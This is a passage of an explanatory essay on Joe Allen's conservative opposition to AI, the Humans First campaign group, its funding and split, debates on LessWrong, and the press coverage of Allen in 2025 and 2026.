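Allen still feared the state on the night he called for its help. Trump had been posting AI-generated pictures of himself with robots, and Allen said Americans could reasonably imagine that "these robot dogs and these robot soldiers will not always be pointed outward".

According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was never convinced by the "doomers" who expect AI to bring collective ruin, but he found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if exaggerated. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in *Dark Aeon*. A movement that grows by alarming people about AI also cannot control how politicians later use that alarm.

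Many of the voters Allen needs have doubts about the state too. Gold cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which a bipartisan majority wanted government to regulate AI, but 61 per cent of Republicans were not confident that it could do so effectively. Dean Ball, who is sceptical of such regulation, told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. By that standard, widespread anger about data centres is a good reason for politicians to act, whatever one thinks of the laws they would pass.

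### If China continues

American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation. Sebastian Mallaby argues in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that these goals conflict. Allen sides with the anxious public, so he needs to address competition with China.

Allen was bleak when he spoke to Hearts of Oak in 2023. He said that if someone destroyed both the World Economic Forum and Silicon Valley, the project would continue in Shenzhen or Beijing. He granted that AI would probably help conservatives win and let them build "war bots". But he thought it hardly mattered who was ahead, because every competitor was "ratcheting it up", and conservatives who expected to go only so far were deluding themselves. He saw China's surveillance system as an open version of what the West was building under an illusion of choice. If so, a country that built the same thing to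 beat China would lose what it was trying to protect.

The best reply to Allen draws on his own complaint about consent. If China gained a decisive lead in military AI, Americans could be subject to decisions made in Beijing by people they can't vote out, sue or boycott. Allen's admission that the work would go on in Shenzhen strengthens this reply, because it means American restraint alone would not stop the technology. He conceded in the same interview that he had no definite answer to how anyone who refuses these tools can compete.

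Still, much of what he dislikes has little to do with the race with China. The United States would not fall behind by keeping AI teachers out of primary schools. Blocking data centres could slow it down, because the most advanced systems need them. For those systems, an agreement between the two countries looks more promising than restraint by one. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, argues for a verified slowdown by both countries. Wright told Lawfare that treating AI as a race with China is self-defeating. But verifying a deal would require intrusive inspections, which would raise Allen's fear of state control again.

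### What Allen wants done

Allen has been much clearer about what he opposes than about what the law should say. He wants government to intervene and companies to answer for the harm their systems do, but neither Semafor nor Gizmodo reports that he named a bill, an agency or a limit on AI systems in Dallas. He told Gold, for a profile earlier in 2026, that he hoped Trump would make "the right choice" on AI and that the president had three years to make it. His advice to individuals is more specific. *Dark Aeon* ends with a 55-point plan for staying human that includes buying a flip phone and greeting the neighbours.

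The vagueness matters because consent could mean several things. A county might vote on a data centre, parents might get a veto over AI in their school, or Congress might pass a national law, and these could easily produce opposite results. Leaving the choice to Trump would give it to an elected official, but that would fall far short of consulting the people affected.

Allen's unstated positions cannot be inferred from Bannon's. At the conference, Bannon demanded an end to economic ties with China, and in late 2025 he led the opposition among Trump's supporters to a federal ban on state AI laws. The programme of Humans First, the campaign group Allen advised and later left, does not settle what Allen wants either. The group's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* makes much the same complaint about consent but rejects a national moratorium on data centres.

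### Ted Kaczynski

One influence on Allen was Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who was a far more extreme opponent of technology. Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Allen came across Kaczynski's manifesto online in the late 1990s, and writes in *Dark Aeon* that "Uncle Ted" made more sense than peaceniks and techies like to admit. Gizmodo reported that Allen praised Kaczynski's writings again during the Dallas debate.

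Allen and Kaczynski overlap most clearly in their fear of dependence. Pessimists Archive's *The Unabomber Was an AI Doomer Obviously* describes a passage in which Kaczynski imagined AI replacing all human labour and leaving people dependent on it. Allen has a similar worry about children who never learn to manage without machines. Sharing such worries does not make anyone an extremist. The philosopher Moen points out in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that some defenders of human enhancement, including Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, have raised some of the same worries.

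Kaczynski thought reform was hopeless and wanted to bring down the whole industrial system, while Allen asks the government for help. Allen told Hearts of Oak in 2023 that forgiveness and "a certain peaceableness" were at the core of Jesus's message, and that he found them the hardest part of Christianity. The remark is evidence of his general outlook on violence, but he was not talking about Kaczynski or the bombings.

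## How conservatives, AI safety advocates and the press responded

No evidence shows that Allen gave a talk at NatCon 5, so nobody can say how conservatives received one. There is some evidence of how they received other speakers' attacks on transhumanism there, mostly from a few press reports and from Miller. Journalists have covered Allen much more fully, but almost all of that coverage dates from 2026, when he was touring the country. An audience at a Dallas church welcomed him warmly in March 2026, but that doesn't show what people at the Washington conference thought six months earlier.

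### The mood at the conference

Miller thought his talk had gone well. He got good questions and interest from conservative media, and he spent three days learning which arguments about AI worked on nationalists and Christians. Speakers tend to judge their own talks generously, and nobody polled the audience, but Nguyen's impression of the crowd and the applause for Bannon also suggest that it was receptive. At least one conservative writer, in a column for The American Conservative, thought the subject was a distraction.

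It is also hard to tell how much of the enthusiasm had to do with transhumanism, because populists were already fighting the tech right over other issues. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a quarrel over immigration, in which Musk and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, faced a base that opposed bringing in even well-paid foreign engineers. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Toscano, the NatCon panellist, said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because the president's main adviser on it represented Big Tech, an objection that does not depend on any view of transhumanism.

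### The argument on LessWrong

On 11 September 2025, Miller posted the text of his talk on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In his introduction to *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he pointed out that most AI safety advocates lean left, while Republicans controlled the federal government, and he thought advocates were ignoring the people best placed to act. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, he had called conservative influencers the best counterweight to Sacks and Andreessen, who had influence with Trump and, in Miller's view, total contempt for AI safety.

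Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong user, liked the goal but complained that Miller had spent much of the talk "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community, instead of looking for common ground. Miller had listed the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the people who expect superintelligence to be their saviour and god. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on making AI safe as a result.

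Miller did not deny it. He replied that laws and treaties would not be enough, so campaigners had to stigmatize everyone building superintelligence. He also said technical safety research often amounted to "safety-washing", which lets companies look responsible while continuing development. This defends his attack on developers, but Sotala was also asking about people who had spent years warning of the extinction Miller fears. Miller's talk had used safety experts' estimates of that risk, and an audience is unlikely to trust the estimates if it has learned to despise the people who made them.

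In the earlier discussion of Nguyen's report, one commenter doubted that Trump's movement would be a steady ally. The commenter argued that loyalty to Trump drives the movement more than any fixed idea does, which leaves an alliance with a "single point of failure" because most of the allies would leave if Trump embraced AI. The commenter also suspected that many complaints at NatCon were about AI having the wrong politics, so a company could satisfy its critics with a chatbot that promoted conservatism. To the commenter, the Catholic Church seemed a more consistent partner. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI, which was a fair question but didn't address the commenter's arguments.

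Later events count against the strong version of this doubt. Trump took the industry's side, but Bannon's wing still fought the federal ban on state AI laws. Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, who calls herself "Trumpy", told CNN's Gold at First Baptist Dallas that she wanted AI development to slow down. Allen, who voted for Trump, told Spitfire News that his support had nothing to do with how the president handled AI, and that Trump had recently been wrong more than once. So far, though, these people have not had to choose between their loyalty and their objections, and the commenter was worried about what they would do if they did.

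### Why AI safety advocates wanted Allen

Warnings of extinction had not moved most of the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Allen constantly talked about jobs and relationships to audiences that few AI researchers meet. He could also follow the researchers' arguments, and safety campaigners began sharing his work in their group chats.

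Allen and the "doomers" agreed that conservatives would join the cause if someone explained it to them. Transformer cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 77 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats wanted guardrails on AI. This suggests that most conservatives already supported guardrails, so organising them may have mattered more than persuading them.

The Verge reported that Max Tegmark, who leads the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, invited Allen to a small meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one in New Orleans in January 2026. Allen was surprised by how quickly such a mixed group agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not have legal personhood.

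About ninety people attended the New Orleans meeting that produced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its signatories reject a "race to replace" people and warn that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity itself. Allen makes a similar complaint, but he usually blames the industry's leaders rather than a fringe. There is no evidence that he supplied the declaration's wording.

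### Humans First

By May 2025, Allen was summing up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First", according to Transformer. That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a research and lobbying non-profit. Allen says they discussed starting a new group that summer, and the Center recruited him as an adviser late in the year. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. By the end of February, Allen had left War Room after five years to help start it, according to Spitfire News, which cited TIME's reporting.

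Humans First began as a non-partisan group with right-wing and left-wing coalitions. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the first, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner, led the second. In March they started a tour that visited four Florida cities in its first week. The group asked politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies and their biggest investors. It also backed a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with chatbot companions.

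Allen lectured at Georgia Tech on the same tour. He finished by offering "Earth first" to the environmentalists in the room, "America first" to the patriots and "humans first" to everybody.

The tour reached a Manhattan church hall on a Tuesday later that month. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak, and the three organisers who spoke were all from the left. About half an hour in, Sacks shared an essay on X by Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, and called the group "a censorship power play". His post drew more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Musk shared it and called the piece "troubling", and Andreessen also shared criticism of the group. At most 75 people were in the hall, so the attack must have introduced Humans First to far more people than the tour had.

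### Whether it was astroturf

Schachtel argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement, recruited Allen to make it look conservative, and meant to use it to censor AI. He was largely right about where the group came from, since staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated it and the Center gave it a loan to start. Schachtel objected that the group's website left this out, though organisers told NBC News and Spitfire News about the Center's role.

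Humans First's funding is harder to trace. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs Open Philanthropy, which Transformer disclosed also pays for most of its own work. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes Open Philanthropy as the source of Humans First's early funding, but the better-documented route is indirect, through Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center and then the Center's loan to Humans First. Kremer told the Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz. In the summer she told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was.

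After Sacks attacked this network of funders on an earlier occasion, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported non-partisan work on managing them. The statement explains Open Philanthropy's motives but does not show how independent a group like Humans First can be.

Allen denied that anyone had used him. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News. His book and slogan came before the talks with the Center, so he did not get his beliefs from it. But Schachtel's point about recruitment could still hold if Allen was sincere, because the Center could have chosen him for meaning what he said and having conservatives' trust.

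The censorship charge is the weakest, because Schachtel quoted no proposal by Humans First to control what AI systems may say. Spitfire News raised a better objection from the left, that age checks reduce privacy. At the New York meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when an organiser asked who worried about mass surveillance, yet the group was promoting a bill that might lead to more of it. When Spitfire News asked Allen about the backlash to age-verification laws, he dismissed it as "bullshit", which is odd because he has warned about digital identity systems for years.

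### The split

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. The left was to form a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original idea was good in theory but that the two sides worked and talked too differently. Transformer thinks the online attacks also mattered a good deal, because Trump listened to the critics and tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats.

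If Transformer is right, the LessWrong commenter had identified a real problem but not the form it would take. Conservatives still criticized AI companies, but loyalty to Trump made it risky for them to do so alongside Democrats.

Allen left because of the split. He admitted to Transformer that a non-partisan movement might be "a pipe dream", but joked that this had never put him off the pipe. He described the group as "undergoing mitosis" and himself as an organelle left floating between the two cells.

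The change did not satisfy the group's conservative critics. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog, objected in June that the group used a progressive fundraising platform. Nathan Leamer, who works for an advocacy group allied with the AI industry, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

Humans First grew anyway. In May it published a letter, signed by more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asking him to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* called the appeal remarkable, but dwelt on the signatories' links to the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. In July the group held a day of protest against data centres, with events in nearly 150 counties. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 protesters of varied politics at one in New Jersey. Most knew little about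 Humans First beyond its name, so their anger evidently did not originate with the national group, whoever had paid to start it.

Ashley Gold (2026) reported for Semafor, in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, that the group had an "America First AI Policy" platform by October. The group kept Allen's slogan, but its demands for export controls, visa restrictions and the testing of new models do not depend on his religious argument or on any opinion about transhumanism.

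### A wider audience

TIME's February 2026 cover story, *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026), was about the backlash against AI. It focused on a bipartisan movement in Virginia, where nearly 200 activists met to share their fears about AI and data centres, and it also profiled Allen. By July, the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita was presenting him as America's new prophet and telling readers that he had made TIME's cover (*„Dolina Krzemowa buduje cyfrowego Antychrysta”. Kaznodzieja straszy AI*, 2026). The first half of that headline means "Silicon Valley is building a digital Antichrist".

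In March, Allen spoke at First Baptist Dallas, a church with about 16,000 members whose pastor is a long-standing ally of Trump. "I sound less crazy now," he told CNN before the talk. One of his slides showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of a shoggoth, a monster from H.P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in the AI industry use as a joke about how little they understand their models. Bannon told CNN that Allen was "perfect for that audience" because of his theology degree and Southern manner. Bannon was not a neutral judge, since he had urged Allen to speak at every church that asked him.

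CNN's July profile said Allen's work was helping to widen a rift on the right over AI. It also reported a June Pew Research Center survey, which found that more Americans thought AI would be bad for society than good. A Pew researcher said that people were growing more negative even as they used chatbots more often, and that younger people were the most negative about AI's effect on society.

The survey does not show that Allen is changing people's minds. A national result cannot separate his influence from that of lost jobs, electricity bills or reports of chatbots harming children. The results also do not match his audience especially well, since many of his listeners are Trump supporters and young respondents were the most pessimistic. In a 2025 Pew survey that Transformer cites, taken before Humans First had held a meeting, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were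 more concerned than excited about AI, though few Democrats watch War Room.

Allen's own account suggests that people were worried before they heard him speak. He told CNN of a "whole cultural matrix that's already filled with this resentment", which would explain why people come to hear him even if he didn't cause their resentment. To measure his effect, a researcher could survey members of several similar churches, have Allen speak at half of the churches, and survey everyone again months later.

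The evidence that Allen has influenced other activists is stronger. The Center for AI Safety took his slogan for its new group. Bannon covered AI regularly on War Room with Allen's guidance, then led the successful fight against the ban on state AI laws. Allen probably deserves some credit for that victory, but nobody has shown how much.

### Since September 2026

Allen's last documented public appearance is his debate with Lonsdale in Dallas on 9 September 2026, which Semafor headlined as a loss for AI. Six days later, the Future of Life Institute was due to hold a "Pro-Human Assembly" with Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears. Before the event, Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, named a dozen speakers, including a Catholic archbishop and the president of a teachers' union. She did not name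 Allen, but her article did not give the full programme.
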